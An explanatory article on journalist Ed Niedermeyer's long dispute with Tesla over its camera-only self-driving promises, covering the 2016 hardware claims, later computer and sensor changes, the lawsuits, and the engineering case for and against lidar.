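# Ed Niedermeyer on Tesla's camera-only self-driving and its rejection of lidar

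## Who Niedermeyer is and what he disputes

Edward Niedermeyer is an American car-industry journalist and a long-standing critic of Tesla, the electric-car maker that Elon Musk runs. Since 2016 he has disputed Musk's promise that Tesla's cars will drive themselves using only the sensors they are built with, which today are essentially cameras. Waymo, the Google sister company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, equips its cars with radar and lidar in addition to cameras. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and Musk considers it unnecessary. Niedermeyer has written two books about Tesla, *Ludicrous* (2019) and *Elon Take the Wheel* (1 December 2026).

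### Career

Niedermeyer began covering the auto industry in 2008, when General Motors and Chrysler were heading for government bailouts. He became editor-in-chief of the website The Truth About Cars and later, according to Lean Blog's *Interview with Edward Niedermeyer on Tesla, Toyota, and the Cultural Lessons* (2019), senior editor for mobility technology at The Drive. He also edited the small site Daily Kanban with Bertel Schmitt, wrote columns for Bloomberg View, and still co-hosts the Autonocast, a podcast on automated driving and the future of transport.

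Niedermeyer's distrust of Tesla began with a station the company had announced in Coalinga, California, where a machine would exchange a car's empty battery for a full one in about 90 seconds. In a January 2022 interview with Current Affairs, *Exposing the Fraudulence of Elon Musk and Tesla*, he recalled that he could find nobody who described using it. He went there on Memorial Day weekend in 2015, one of the busiest of the year, and found it closed. Drivers were queuing at the ordinary chargers next to it, and some told him they would gladly have paid hundreds of dollars for a swap. Tesla had brought in extra chargers and was running them on diesel generators.

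California gave carmakers extra zero-emission credits for cars that could refuel quickly, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla battery swapping* reported a common assumption that Tesla had opened its battery-swap station only to justify those credits. The report of generators comes from Niedermeyer himself, but others confirmed that hardly anyone swapped batteries. Fortune (2015) reported that the programme was going unused after a first round of about 200 invitations. Tesla's chief technology officer had told investors that "hundreds" of cars were taking part, but the company later told Daily Kanban that it had invited hundreds of owners and only a small fraction had joined.

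Niedermeyer concluded that such cynicism is never isolated ("There's never just one cockroach") and started investigating the rest of the company. It was a good reason to check Tesla's other claims, but it didn't show whether any of them were true.

### Tesla's attack on his motives

In June 2016, before the column that opened his argument over self-driving, Niedermeyer published *Tesla Suspension Breakage* in Daily Kanban. It described a Model S with 70,000 miles on it whose front suspension had broken. Tesla had offered to pay half of the $3,100 repair bill if the owner signed a "Goodwill Agreement" requiring him to keep the matter confidential. Niedermeyer argued that such agreements could stop owners from reporting defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, which depends on those reports. He acknowledged that his larger suspicion, that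 Tesla was concealing a safety defect, rested on "a lot of 'ifs'".

Tesla answered with a blog post titled "A Grain of Salt", which Electric Cars Report's *Tesla responds to Model S suspension failure allegations* (2016) reprinted in full. Tesla spent most of the post disputing the allegations. It denied any defect, attributed the problem on one car to unusual rust, saying its owner lived down a long dirt road, said NHTSA had opened no formal investigation, and denied ever asking a customer not to talk to regulators. It also called Niedermeyer "the blogger who fabricated this issue" and linked him to "Tesla Death Watch", a series that had counted down to the company's collapse since 2008. It asked whether he wanted to set "a world record for axe-grinding" or whether he or his associates stood to gain from a lower share price. Tesla noted that investors had bet billions of dollars against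 its stock, but offered no evidence that he was one of them.

The Death Watch series was a fair point against Niedermeyer. Electrek, an electric-car news site, wrote that he had run it, predicted Tesla's death for years, and given up in 2010.

Niedermeyer was right about Tesla's nondisclosure agreements, but at the time NHTSA did not support his suspicion of a hidden suspension defect. Shepardson (2016), in *Tesla to clarify how customers may disclose problems*, reported for Reuters that the agency had called the nondisclosure agreement "troublesome" and that Tesla had rewritten it to the agency's satisfaction. Musk conceded that the company had been wrong about the dirt road. But NHTSA had found no safety problem with the suspensions "to date". Musk also said that 37 of the 40 suspension complaints on file were fraudulent because they gave false locations or vehicle numbers. The agency would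 not comment on that figure, although The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla Model S investigated for suspension problems* found that a single "concerned citizen" had filed 14 of the 21 complaints about the 2015 model.

When Current Affairs raised the post in 2022, Niedermeyer replied that Tesla and its supporters "never address the substance" of criticism and always attack the critic. That overstates what happened in this episode, because Tesla made four substantive points before it turned to his motives. His complaint is more justified when applied to Tesla's insinuation that he had a financial interest, which Tesla did nothing to support.

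After *Ludicrous* appeared, Niedermeyer worked as communications director of Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), according to his FAV Summit speaker biography, *Ed Niedermeyer*. PAVE is a coalition of companies, non-profit groups and academic institutions that promotes public understanding of automated vehicles. Electronic Design's *Automakers, Tech Companies Unite to Spread the Word About Self-Driving* (2019) listed Tesla's competitors Waymo, General Motors and Toyota among PAVE's first members, along with the chip suppliers Mobileye and Nvidia. PAVE later announced that Velodyne, which made the lidar sensors Musk rejects, had joined. Niedermeyer is now programme director of the Ride AI Summit, a conference for the driving-automation industry. These affiliations are relevant to judging his view, but they cannot explain where it came from, because he first published it in 2016,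 more than two years before PAVE existed.

### Sensors, levels and product names

The three main sensors determine distance in different ways. A camera records the light that reaches it from each direction, which gives a detailed but flat image, so software has to infer how far away things are. The software can compare two views of an object taken from different positions, or track how the object shifts as the car moves. It can also use a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to estimate distance from cues such as apparent size.

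Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo. An approaching or receding object also changes the echo's frequency, so radar can measure relative speed directly. It works in darkness and fog, but conventional car radar gives only a coarse picture of an object's shape.

Lidar does the same timing with laser light. If a pulse returns after a time *t*, the surface it struck is *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light and dividing by two accounts for the round trip. A wall 30 metres away returns the pulse after about 200 billionths of a second. Lidar sends out many thousands of pulses each second in different directions to build a three-dimensional map of points. It cannot tell a red traffic light from a green one, so cars that use it also carry cameras and combine the data, which engineers call sensor fusion. Everyone in this dispute would use cameras, but they disagree over whether distances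 inferred from images are reliable enough when no other sensor measures them.

SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from 0 to 5, and three of its grades matter here:

- **Level 2:** the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human must watch the road the whole time and remains responsible.
- **Level 4:** the car needs no human to take over, but only within its operational design domain, meaning the places and conditions for which its makers designed it. That might be one city in reasonable weather.
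- **Level 5:** the car can drive itself anywhere a human could.

A Level 4 car may drive as well as a Level 5 car would, but it operates only within a set boundary, where its developers can map the streets and test for the conditions it will meet.

Autopilot, which Tesla released to customers in 2015, is a Level 2 system. In a June 2016 statement that Consumer Watchdog reproduced, Tesla called it "an assist feature" and told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Full Self-Driving, or FSD, is a more expensive package that Tesla has sold since October 2016, promising that it would eventually make the car autonomous. The American version in customers' cars is now labelled "Supervised" and is also Level 2, though it handles city streets as well as motorways. Tesla's robotaxi service is separate and much smaller. Lambert (2026) reported in October, in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla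 Robotaxis speed in school zones*, that it had about 1,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA.

### The positions

Musk argues that people drive with two eyes and a brain, so cameras and a good enough neural network should do the same. On this view, lidar adds cost and solves a problem that software will solve anyway. Tesla preferred cheap hardware before it committed to cameras alone. Fortune (2016) contrasted Google's very expensive lidar with Tesla's mix of cameras, ultrasound and radar, and Tesla only began to drop the radar in 2021.

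Niedermeyer makes several claims in reply, and some could be right even if others are wrong. One is about the cars Tesla was selling in 2016. In his Bloomberg View column that October, he reported that independent experts and people at rival firms considered the new sensors insufficient for Level 5. He was passing on their judgement, and some of them had an obvious interest in it.

Niedermeyer also disputes the goal itself. In the 2022 interview he called a car that drives itself everywhere on cameras "an absolute fantasy" and claimed that no other developer was attempting Level 5. He argues that a neural network makes probable guesses, which are a poor basis for decisions that can kill. He accepts that every self-driving car relies on such guesses, but says serious developers add other safeguards and restrict the car to a limited area, where they can be far more certain of the result. He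 therefore objects to combining cameras alone with no limit on where the car can drive. A camera-only taxi confined to part of one city would be a weaker test of his claim than one that could drive anywhere.

His charge of deception concerns who paid for FSD more than which sensors it used. Venture capitalists, he argued, know they are funding something risky and have some ability to judge it. Musk took the money from ordinary car buyers, who in 2016 could not tell "what was real and what wasn't". In Niedermeyer's judgment this was "unambiguous fraud", and he believes Tesla would have failed without it. He qualified the charge slightly in the same conversation, saying that Musk "didn't set out to defraud people" but set out to accomplish something and then needed new promises to fund the old ones. Even if Tesla perfected camera-only driving tomorrow, the complaint would still apply to anyone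 who bought FSD in 2016 and scrapped the car before it drove itself.

He also argues that overselling is dangerous because human attention is limited. A person supervising a system that nearly always works has to stay alert for a rare failure and then grasp the whole situation at once. Niedermeyer, citing decades of behavioural research, maintains that everybody eventually fails at this, including good drivers. He says Google tested a similar product in 2012, found its testers eating, putting on make-up and using laptops at the wheel, and decided not to release it until the car needed no supervision. Tesla released Autopilot even though drivers still had to supervise it. He also describes an experiment in which researchers gave two groups the same system under different names, and the group whose version had a name suggesting self-driving used it less safely. If that result holds generally,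 the name "Full Self-Driving" makes people drive less safely, whatever sensors the car has.

Niedermeyer does not oppose automated driving, but this argument leads him to worry about trust. He told Current Affairs that the technology has "a ton of future promise". He also said that passengers must put their lives in a company's hands, and that Tesla's conduct could turn the public against every developer. One would expect this view from someone who has worked for PAVE. His prediction about public opinion is harder to check than his claims about hardware.

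### From "deeply impressive" to "fraud"

Niedermeyer used to be less harsh. In his 2016 column, which Business Standard reprinted as *Only thing on autopilot at Tesla is hype machine*, he called Tesla's system "deeply impressive" and praised the data that its customers' cars could collect. He wrote that the news would have been unambiguously good if Tesla had presented the new hardware as one more step towards autonomy, but he objected to the promise Tesla attached to it.

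*Ludicrous*, published in August 2019, set that objection within a wider history of the company. Its publisher, BenBella Books, describes the book's thesis as a disconnect between Tesla's popular image and its daily reality. According to the description, Tesla neglected the car industry's careful, zero-defects methods and kept attention on the future while it missed deadlines. The publisher also raised doubts about Tesla's survival, which now look misplaced. In 2022, Niedermeyer admitted that he had been wrong to assume public perception would eventually match the facts again.

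By then he was calling FSD a fraud without reservation. His view had changed in large part because so much time had passed. Musk had described self-driving as a solved problem, perhaps 18 months away, and five years later his supporters were asking for another five. Niedermeyer compared them to people who still insisted that Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in scandal, had only needed more time.

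*Elon Take the Wheel* is entirely about self-driving. Its publisher, BenBella Books, describes it as the product of nearly a decade of research, including interviews with Tesla insiders and automation experts. According to BenBella, Tesla's promises have run into technical limits while rivals expand driverless services, and regulators, financial markets and the press have all failed to confront the risks. BenBella's wording is careful, with references to "the public debate" and "competing narratives", but interviewers have put the thesis more bluntly. In *Elon Musk's Self-Driving Dead End*, Cooper (2026) said the book showed that Musk's approach was "fundamentally dishonest, impossible, and highly dangerous from the start". Two days later, in the notes to *Elon Musk's Autopilot Put Profit Before Safety*, Tech Won't Save Us (2026) accused Musk of rushing out the technology to lift Tesla's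 share price, "with fatal results".

Those phrases come from sympathetic podcast hosts, but the subtitle, *The Danger and Delusion of Tesla's Self-Driving Technology*, is almost as harsh. "Impossible" is the hardest claim to prove in Cooper's summary. "Dishonest from the start" is easier to test, because Tesla made its promises in public and gave dates for many of them.

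## Tesla's promises and hardware changes since 2016

On 19 October 2016 Tesla announced that every car it built from then on would have the hardware to drive itself. Each would have eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors (which detect nearby objects with pulses of sound), a forward-facing radar and a computer 40 times faster than the previous one, but no lidar. *4 Reasons Why Tesla’s Autonomous Driving Announcement Matters* (Korosec, 2016) put the price of the self-driving package at $8,000. Tesla said the equipment would allow self-driving in "almost all circumstances" and believed the car would be at least twice as safe as an average human driver.

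Tesla said it still had to validate the software and get regulators' approval, but it presented the hardware as complete. Owners would be allowed to lend a self-driving Tesla to friends, but could earn money from it only through a "Tesla Network" that the company would describe the following year. Mike Ramsey, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Korosec, "We now have a price for full autonomy."

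At this point Tesla still planned to use radar as well as cameras. The month before, it had said that radar would become Autopilot's primary sensor instead of a supplement to the camera, as Morris (2016) reported in *Tesla Shifting Autopilot from Camera to Radar-Based Sensing*. The change followed the first death of a driver using Autopilot, in a crash that May. The crash suggested that the camera-based system might have trouble with overhanging objects.

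Tesla acknowledged that radar is worse than a camera at detecting people and has serious trouble with wood and plastic. Metal reflects radar so strongly that the hollow base of a drink can may look like a large obstacle. Tesla planned to track objects over successive moments and to use its customers' cars to compile a list of harmless signs and bridges. It would let radar trigger the brakes only once false alarms were rare. The hardware Tesla called sufficient in October therefore included a sensor it had just decided to rely on more, and less than five years later it began building cars without radar.

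### Niedermeyer's column

Niedermeyer responded that week in a Bloomberg View column, which IndustryWeek ran as *The Only Thing on Autopilot at Tesla Is the Hype Machine* (2016). Unnamed experts and competitors had told him that Tesla's sensors fell short of Level 5. They wanted lidar all the way round the car, along with more and better radar and several cameras with different apertures at each position.

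This is weak evidence about what a self-driving car needs. Niedermeyer did not say how many people he had asked or why they thought each sensor necessary. The competitors had a stake in the answer, since Google, Ford and other carmakers were developing driverless cars with lidar. The independent experts may have had no such stake, but readers cannot check that. The prediction was also fairly safe, since no company had achieved Level 5 with any set of sensors. The column does show that people in the industry disputed Tesla's claim from the first week.

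After quoting representatives of Tesla's competitors against it, Niedermeyer credited the company with an advantage in data. He wrote that rival developers extrapolated from data collected by small test fleets, whereas every Tesla on the road could record conditions that a test fleet might never encounter. That would help Tesla check its software and satisfy new federal guidelines, which called for detailed evidence of how automated systems behaved in different conditions.

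His main complaint was about what drivers would believe. He argued that regulators and critics worried less about technical failures than about the gap between what owners expected of the system and what it could do. His example was Joshua Brown, the driver killed that May. The wreckage contained a DVD player, which many people took as a sign that Brown had trusted the car to drive itself. Niedermeyer acknowledged that Tesla's website mentioned validation and regulatory approval, but thought the hype had drowned this out. Musk had told journalists that they were "killing people" if their negative articles put people off autonomous vehicles. Niedermeyer agreed that automation could save lives, but replied that reporting on Brown's death might have saved some too, by warning owners not to trust Autopilot too far.

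This argument does not depend on Niedermeyer's anonymous sources, and it has held up better than the list of sensors. Ten years later, Tesla was still qualifying a large promise in small print. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, reported that Musk was promoting the system as safer mobility for older people while Tesla's fine print required the 93-year-old in its advertisement to watch the road.

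In the column, Niedermeyer also guessed at Tesla's motives. He thought prestige was the simplest explanation. But he pointed out that Tesla had been cutting prices to meet its delivery targets, and suggested that it could lift sales by making every car it had already sold look obsolete. He offered no evidence that anyone at Tesla had planned this.

### The demonstration video

Tesla supported its announcement with a short film of a car driving itself to the company's offices. The opening caption said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, and added, "He is not doing anything. The car is driving itself." Niedermeyer called the film "hardly proof", because it was brief and edited and graduate-school projects could already navigate the Stanford area.

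Ashok Elluswamy, who ran Tesla's Autopilot software, later described under oath how the company had made its 2016 demonstration. According to The Autopian, which quotes a Reuters report on the transcript, Tesla used three-dimensional mapping on a route chosen in advance, from a house in Menlo Park to its headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers took control during test runs. A test car hit a fence in the company car park while Tesla was trying to show the car parking with nobody in it. Elluswamy defended the demonstration by saying Tesla had meant to show what it could build into the system, not what customers could use in 2016.

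That would be a reasonable defence of a film labelled as a prototype, but the caption used the present tense to describe the car as driving itself. Also, mapping and rehearsing one route in advance shows only that a car can follow that route, not that it can drive anywhere.

The automated-vehicle engineer Mahmood Hikmet linked the deposition to the 2018 crash that killed Walter Huang, who was using Autopilot. Hikmet was appalled that Elluswamy did not know the term "operational design domain". Elluswamy may have understood the concept without knowing its name, but it is basic to Niedermeyer's objection that Tesla set no proper limits on where its cars could drive themselves.

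California requires companies that test autonomous cars on its public roads to report each disengagement, when the system hands over to a human or a human overrides it. Niedermeyer says Tesla tested for about 500 miles in this period, with a disengagement every 3.3 miles. Tesla's report to the state for 2016 listed 182 disengagements over 550 miles, or one every 3.0 miles, so his figures are close but slightly understate the disengagement rate.

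These figures still need careful reading, because a cautious test driver may take over long before anything goes wrong, and 550 miles is a very small sample. The report does show that Tesla's software was nowhere near driving without help when the company began selling the package. It doesn't show whether the cameras were adequate, because better software might have driven much further with the same cameras.

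### Changes to the cars

Tesla has replaced the computer twice since 2016 and has removed two of the three kinds of sensor it described as sufficient that year. Motor Authority gives the dates when Tesla removed radar from each model. Several later entries in the table come from reports of Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, including two from Chinese news sites, IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026) and 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026).

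| Date | Hardware | Tesla's position |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Hardware 2: eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors, one radar | Every new car has what it needs for full self-driving |
| August 2017 | Hardware 2.5: a modestly improved computer with more backup wiring | Hardware 2 should still be enough |
| 2019 | Hardware 3: a computer built around Tesla's own chip | Musk speaks of upgrading about 500,000 Hardware 2 cars |
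| May 2021 | Tesla drops radar from the North American Model 3 and Model Y | Cameras and neural networks will deliver Full Self-Driving |
| July 2021 | Tesla sells Hardware 3 computers to owners of older cars who want to subscribe to FSD | The upgrade is free only for those who bought FSD outright |
| February 2022 | Tesla drops radar from the North American Model S and Model X | Other markets will follow later |
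| October 2022 | Tesla starts dropping ultrasonic sensors | Cameras will take over their work |
| 2023 | Hardware 4, also called AI4: a faster computer and sharper cameras | Hardware 3 cars remain part of the self-driving plan |
| January 2025 | No change | Musk says Tesla will have to replace the Hardware 3 computers of people who bought FSD |
| April 2026 | Tesla announces a retrofit for Hardware 3 | Musk concedes that Hardware 3 cannot drive unsupervised |
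| December 2026 | No retrofit date | Musk blames a chip flaw and holds out a discount or a transfer of the FSD package |
| Second quarter of 2027 (planned) | AI5 chip enters mass production | Unsupervised driving reaches customers' cars |

Tesla told buyers of Hardware 2 cars that the hardware for self-driving was already in place, but Musk gave up that claim within three years. In a July 2019 tweet that The Autopian reproduces, he wrote that Tesla could have a million robotaxis by the end of 2020 "if we upgrade existing HW2 fleet of ~500k" and built as many new cars. The robotaxis did not arrive in 2020. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot*, Tesla raised more than $2 billion in 2019 after Musk made several such predictions. This fits Niedermeyer's account that Tesla funds old promises by making new ones, although investors had other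 reasons to buy the shares.

Tesla replaced older computers for free for owners who had paid for FSD, but not for those who had only bought the car. When it began offering FSD as a monthly subscription in July 2021, owners with an older computer had to buy a new one before subscribing, even though Tesla had told them their cars already had the necessary hardware. Tesla first charged $1,500 for the computer, then lowered the price to $1,000 after complaints.

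The removal of radar is harder to judge. Musk called radar one of the last "crutches" on the way to full autonomy and thought cameras would do better without it. Motor Authority found the decision puzzling, since most other companies believed that more automation required more sensors. In the first cars without radar, Tesla limited Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, to 80 miles an hour and a longer following distance. It also warned that Smart Summon, which brings a parked car to its owner, and Emergency Lane Departure Avoidance might be switched off at delivery.

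Tesla told customers with existing orders about the change before delivery and promised to restore the features within weeks through software updates. The restrictions are evidence that the camera software could not yet do everything the combined system had done when Tesla stopped fitting radar, but poor evidence that it never could, because Tesla presented them as temporary and software can improve after a car is sold.

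### Hardware 3 and the missing retrofit

About four million cars have Hardware 3, most of them built between 2019 and 2023. Tesla used to explain the cars' shortcomings by saying that self-driving needed more computing than it had expected. At the December 2026 meeting, when an owner asked about the computer's memory, Musk instead said that Hardware 3 could move data to and from memory at only about an eighth of AI4's rate, when it should have reached a third. He blamed a component design that Tesla had licensed from another company for the chip's network controller, and said it was "like" a hardware defect. He did not name the supplier or say when Tesla had found the problem.

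Memory bandwidth matters because a neural network consists largely of stored numbers, which the chip has to fetch from memory each time it analyses new images. In 2019 Tesla gave the Hardware 3 chip's bandwidth as 68 gigabytes a second, and it gives AI4's as 224. Musk's figure of one-eighth of AI4's bandwidth would put Hardware 3 at 28 gigabytes a second, about 40% of its advertised rate. If a car analysed its surroundings thirty times a second, Hardware 3 could then read less than one gigabyte each time, against about seven and a half for AI4. Engineers can shrink a network to fit, but it usually loses some accuracy.

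Neither explanation does much to justify the original promise. If Tesla underestimated the computing it needed, it had no sound basis for telling buyers that their cars had enough. If a faulty component is to blame, the forecast may have been more reasonable, but Tesla still has to explain why owners didn't learn of the fault until December 2026. Both explanations could be true, since even a chip that worked as designed would have had less than a third of AI4's bandwidth.

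It is still unclear what owners will get. Schock (2026), in *Tesla HW3*, judges that the retrofit Tesla announced in April is in practice no longer on offer, and that owners are getting a cut-down version of FSD 14 that they must supervise. There were already signs of this in July, when, according to Haberler's *Tesla HW3 Donanım Yükseltmesi Belirsizliğini Koruyor* (2026), Tesla gave neither a date nor a commitment and Musk pointed to newer computers still in development.

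In October, shareholder votes ranked a question about free Hardware 3 upgrades fifth on the list for Tesla's earnings call. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company skipped it and answered lower-ranked questions.

Musk most recently suggested that Hardware 3 owners may transfer their FSD package to another car or receive a discount, which WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) describes as a discount on a new car. Neither option is a refund, and both are most useful to someone who buys another Tesla. The discount would roughly match Niedermeyer's 2016 suggestion that Tesla could sell cars by making the old ones obsolete. Tesla may not have intended this, since replacing the computers in millions of cars would be expensive enough to explain its reluctance to do so.

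Tesla still promises unsupervised driving to other customers. On the October call Elluswamy, now Tesla's head of AI, said the software in its robotaxis would reach customers' cars with version 15 of FSD, "somewhere around Q2 next year". He must have meant cars with AI4, since Tesla has ruled out Hardware 3 and does not expect to mass-produce AI5 before that quarter. Version 15 began reaching North American drivers on 21 November 2026. Tesla says it handles critical safety situations 25 times better than the previous version, but drivers must still supervise it.

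### The lawsuits

Buyers have sued over Tesla's claim that cars sold since October 2016 had the hardware for full self-driving, but no court has yet decided whether it was false. In 2025, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that thousands of buyers could sue together, finding that they had probably seen the claim on Tesla's website. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reported that an appeals court overturned her order in October 2026. The three judges said the buyers could not show that every member of the group had been exposed to the claim.

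Tesla denies the allegations. The ruling was a victory for the company because few people will sue alone over a package that cost a few thousand dollars. But the court did not decide whether the hardware was adequate, and the case continues. The buyers' lawyers complained that the judges had underestimated how central the hardware statement was to Tesla's marketing.

Courts elsewhere have not settled the matter either. A Beijing court has held its first hearing in a consumer case over FSD, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faceing China Lawsuit Over FSD Feature* (2026). In Australia, owners of the Model 3 and Model Y are suing over autonomous capability, battery range and sudden unprompted braking. That case was still at the stage of exchanging evidence, with no settlement, according to Levine's *Tesla Australia Self-Driving Class Action Update* (2025, revised August 2026).

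### Hardware and cameras

Niedermeyer was right that Tesla's 2016 cars could not do what the company promised, but perhaps not for the reasons his sources gave. They pointed to missing sensors, but the shortcomings Tesla has admitted were in its computers: Hardware 2 needed a new one, and Hardware 3 had too little memory bandwidth. Buyers who were promised a self-driving car have the same grievance either way, but the difference matters to the argument about lidar because a faster computer can extract more information from the same cameras.

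Even if Tesla's promises about Hardware 2 and Hardware 3 were both false, cameras may still prove sufficient with AI4 or a later computer. Tesla's record is a good reason to distrust its current date for unsupervised driving. Whether cameras can ever be enough depends on how reliably software can judge distance from images, especially in glare, darkness and bad weather.

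## The engineering case for and against cameras alone

### Niedermeyer's argument from probability

Speaking to Current Affairs in 2022, Niedermeyer based his case against Tesla's promise of Level 5 on how certain a driverless car has to be. He said neural networks perform "probabilistic inference", and that developers could get to "that 99.999%" only with a carefully designed system in a limited domain.

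He did not say what the 99.999% would measure. If it is the share of miles driven without a serious error, the car would make one such error every 100,000 miles. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *To Lidar or Not To Lidar*, puts the human record at roughly one death per 100 million miles, so the car would match human drivers only if no more than one in 1,000 of its serious errors was fatal. If it is the share of images read correctly, a system with one camera taking 30 images a second would misread an image about once an hour. The figure is best read as shorthand for "extremely reliable".

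Lidar systems also rely on inference. Lidar measures how far away a surface is, but software still has to infer whether a cluster of points is a child or a dustbin, and where it will go next. A camera-only car differs in that it may have to infer distance too, and it has no other kind of sensor to reveal a wrong guess.

Niedermeyer's objection to pursuing a car that can drive itself anywhere would apply whatever sensors Tesla used, because every new road and climate adds rare situations. Waymo's cars have lidar, and the company still restricts where they go. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, made a point similar to Niedermeyer's about Level 5 in Michigan Engineering's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses prescience and patience* (2025). He said that building confidence that the technology could handle any situation in any condition was harder than achieving the capability itself.

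After Tesla's 2019 "Autonomy Day" for investors, Niedermeyer and his co-hosts on the Autonocast podcast discussed a demonstration video that, according to the episode notes, contained few challenging roads or situations.

### Measuring distance with cameras

A network can learn to estimate distance from a single image, but some images are ambiguous. Leaf Jiang, who runs the camera company NODAR, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* that an adult 50 metres away can look like a child at 25. A person 1.8 metres tall at 50 metres appears the same height in the image as one 0.9 metres tall at 25 metres. The network has to use other cues to tell them apart, such as body proportions or where the feet meet the road. If it mistakes the child for the adult, the car has half as much room to stop as its software calculates.

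Two cameras can avoid this problem by triangulation. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and its distance is

*Z* = *fB*/*d*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the gap between the cameras and *d* is the shift between the images in pixels. Suppose *f* is 2,000 pixels and the cameras are 10 centimetres apart. An object 50 metres away then shifts by only four pixels, and an error of half a pixel puts it anywhere from 44 to 57 metres away. With the cameras 1.2 metres apart the shift is 48 pixels, and the same error changes the answer by about half a metre.

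Kilian Weinberger, a computer-vision researcher at Cornell, told IEEE Spectrum in 2021 that Tesla's front cameras were too close together for triangulation, so the company was probably relying on learned cues. The transport writer Andrew Miller says in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that Tesla uses both overlapping cameras and the car's own motion. The two accounts may be compatible, since cameras set close together can still help at short range.

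Jason Devitt, whose company Compound Eye develops camera-based 3D perception, made a version of this criticism on Niedermeyer's podcast in March 2022. He said that if he ran Tesla's programme, he would not start by restoring radar or adding lidar. "I would move the cameras on the car," he said, according to the company's account of the interview (Compound Eye, 2022). The company also pointed out that a car cannot use its own motion to judge distance while standing still, for example when waiting to turn across oncoming traffic. Compound Eye had a product to sell, but the geometry supports its point. If Devitt is right, Niedermeyer's argument applies more to Tesla's camera placement than to cameras in general.

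Weinberger's own work narrowed the gap with lidar. In 2019 he and his colleagues at Cornell converted distances estimated from camera images into a 3D map of points like the one lidar produces, a method they called "pseudo-lidar". The method raised the accuracy of detecting objects within 30 metres from 22% to 74% on a standard set of driving scenes. Much of the earlier weakness had therefore come from the format of the distance data, not from the cameras. Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said the following year that Tesla was using the technique.

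Depth estimation from camera images has improved since then. Depth Pro, a model that Apple researchers published in 2024, estimates absolute distances from a single photograph in about a third of a second, without needing information about the lens. These results undermine any claim that cameras cannot provide depth. They are weaker evidence about safety, because a model can be accurate on average and still fail on the unusual scenes that cause crashes.

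### The comparison with human drivers

At Autonomy Day, Karpathy reminded the audience that they had driven there without "shooting lasers out of your eyes". He also argued that a car has to understand images even with lidar, because road signs and traffic lights are made for human eyes. He called lidar a shortcut that gave developers "a false sense of progress". Karpathy was right about the signs, but human driving shows only that human eyes and a human brain are enough. Tesla also has to show that its cameras and computer are a good enough substitute.

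John Krafcik, a former chief executive of Waymo, says Tesla's cameras don't see as well as a person with normal eyesight. In Electrek's *Waymo founder John Krafcik*, he described a car with seven five-megapixel cameras, only one with a narrow view, and put its effective eyesight at 20/60 or 20/70. A person with 20/60 vision has to be 20 feet from a sign to read what someone with normal sight can read from 60 feet.

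Krafcik's estimate is plausible for a wide-angle camera. A five-megapixel image is about 2,600 pixels across, or about 22 pixels per degree over a 120-degree view. Normal eyesight corresponds to roughly 60 pixels per degree, so the camera's vision is about 20/55. But human eyesight reaches normal sharpness only in a small central area, while a car's cameras cover every direction at once and aren't subject to fatigue. His point about sharpness is also an argument for better cameras, which Tesla could fit without adding lidar.

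Miller correctly points out that people also drive by hearing sirens and feeling the tyres lose grip, but a car can have microphones and motion sensors without lidar. His more relevant objection is that cameras still cannot match human eyes at night. Human eyes have separate cells for low light.

When Tesla extended the closing time of its Austin robotaxi service from 10 to 11 p.m. in October 2026, Musk said the main remaining problem was pets that are hard to see, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, replied that lidar helps in this situation because it supplies its own light, while a camera needs light and contrast.

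Lidar would make the problem easier but would not guarantee a solution. If its pulses are a tenth of a degree apart, they land about nine centimetres apart at 50 metres, so only two or three in each row would hit a kitten 20 centimetres long. Musk's explanation also bears on Niedermeyer's other objection. Tesla is closing the service at night because of what the cameras cannot reliably detect, which limits the operational design domain, as Niedermeyer says a serious developer should.

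Dolgov accepts more of Tesla's argument than Krafcik does. In a talk quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), he said cameras were a "very reasonable way to go" for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human performance. But he argued that weak sensors would make progress level off too early for a company aiming for full autonomy and safety far better than a human driver's. One of his examples, which Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand* repeats, was a Phoenix dust storm in which lidar detected a pedestrian when the cameras picked up almost nothing.

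Dolgov runs a company that has spent years developing lidar, and one dust storm cannot establish the limits of cameras. Many crashes happen because drivers are drunk, distracted or asleep, so a car that saw no better than a person but always paid attention could still be safer than the average driver. Dolgov's distinction still matters because Tesla said in 2016 that its cars would be at least twice as safe as human drivers. But his concession also counts against the claim that camera-only autonomy is impossible, since a car that matched human drivers would be a considerable achievement.

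### Cost and data

Musk's 2019 objection to lidar was largely about money. He compared fitting a car with several expensive sensors to having several appendixes. According to Miller, a Waymo car at the time might have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, while Tesla's equipment added about $2,000 to the cost of a car.

Lidar prices have since fallen sharply. Velodyne's roof-mounted lidar cost about $75,000 in 2007. By 2020 the company was offering units for cars at around $500 each in large volumes, although these were not direct replacements for the original. Miller cites industry projections that a full set of sensors, including several lidars, could add $2,000 to $3,000 to the cost of a car by 2030.

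A $3,000 set of sensors would be a small expense for a taxi, since it would cost one cent a mile over 300,000 miles. A company that sells a million cars a year would spend $3 billion a year to put the sensors in all of them, and many of the buyers might never pay for self-driving. Tesla's reasoning therefore makes more sense for the cars it sells to the public than for its robotaxis. In 2022, Niedermeyer complained that Musk had persuaded people that such choices involve no trade-off.

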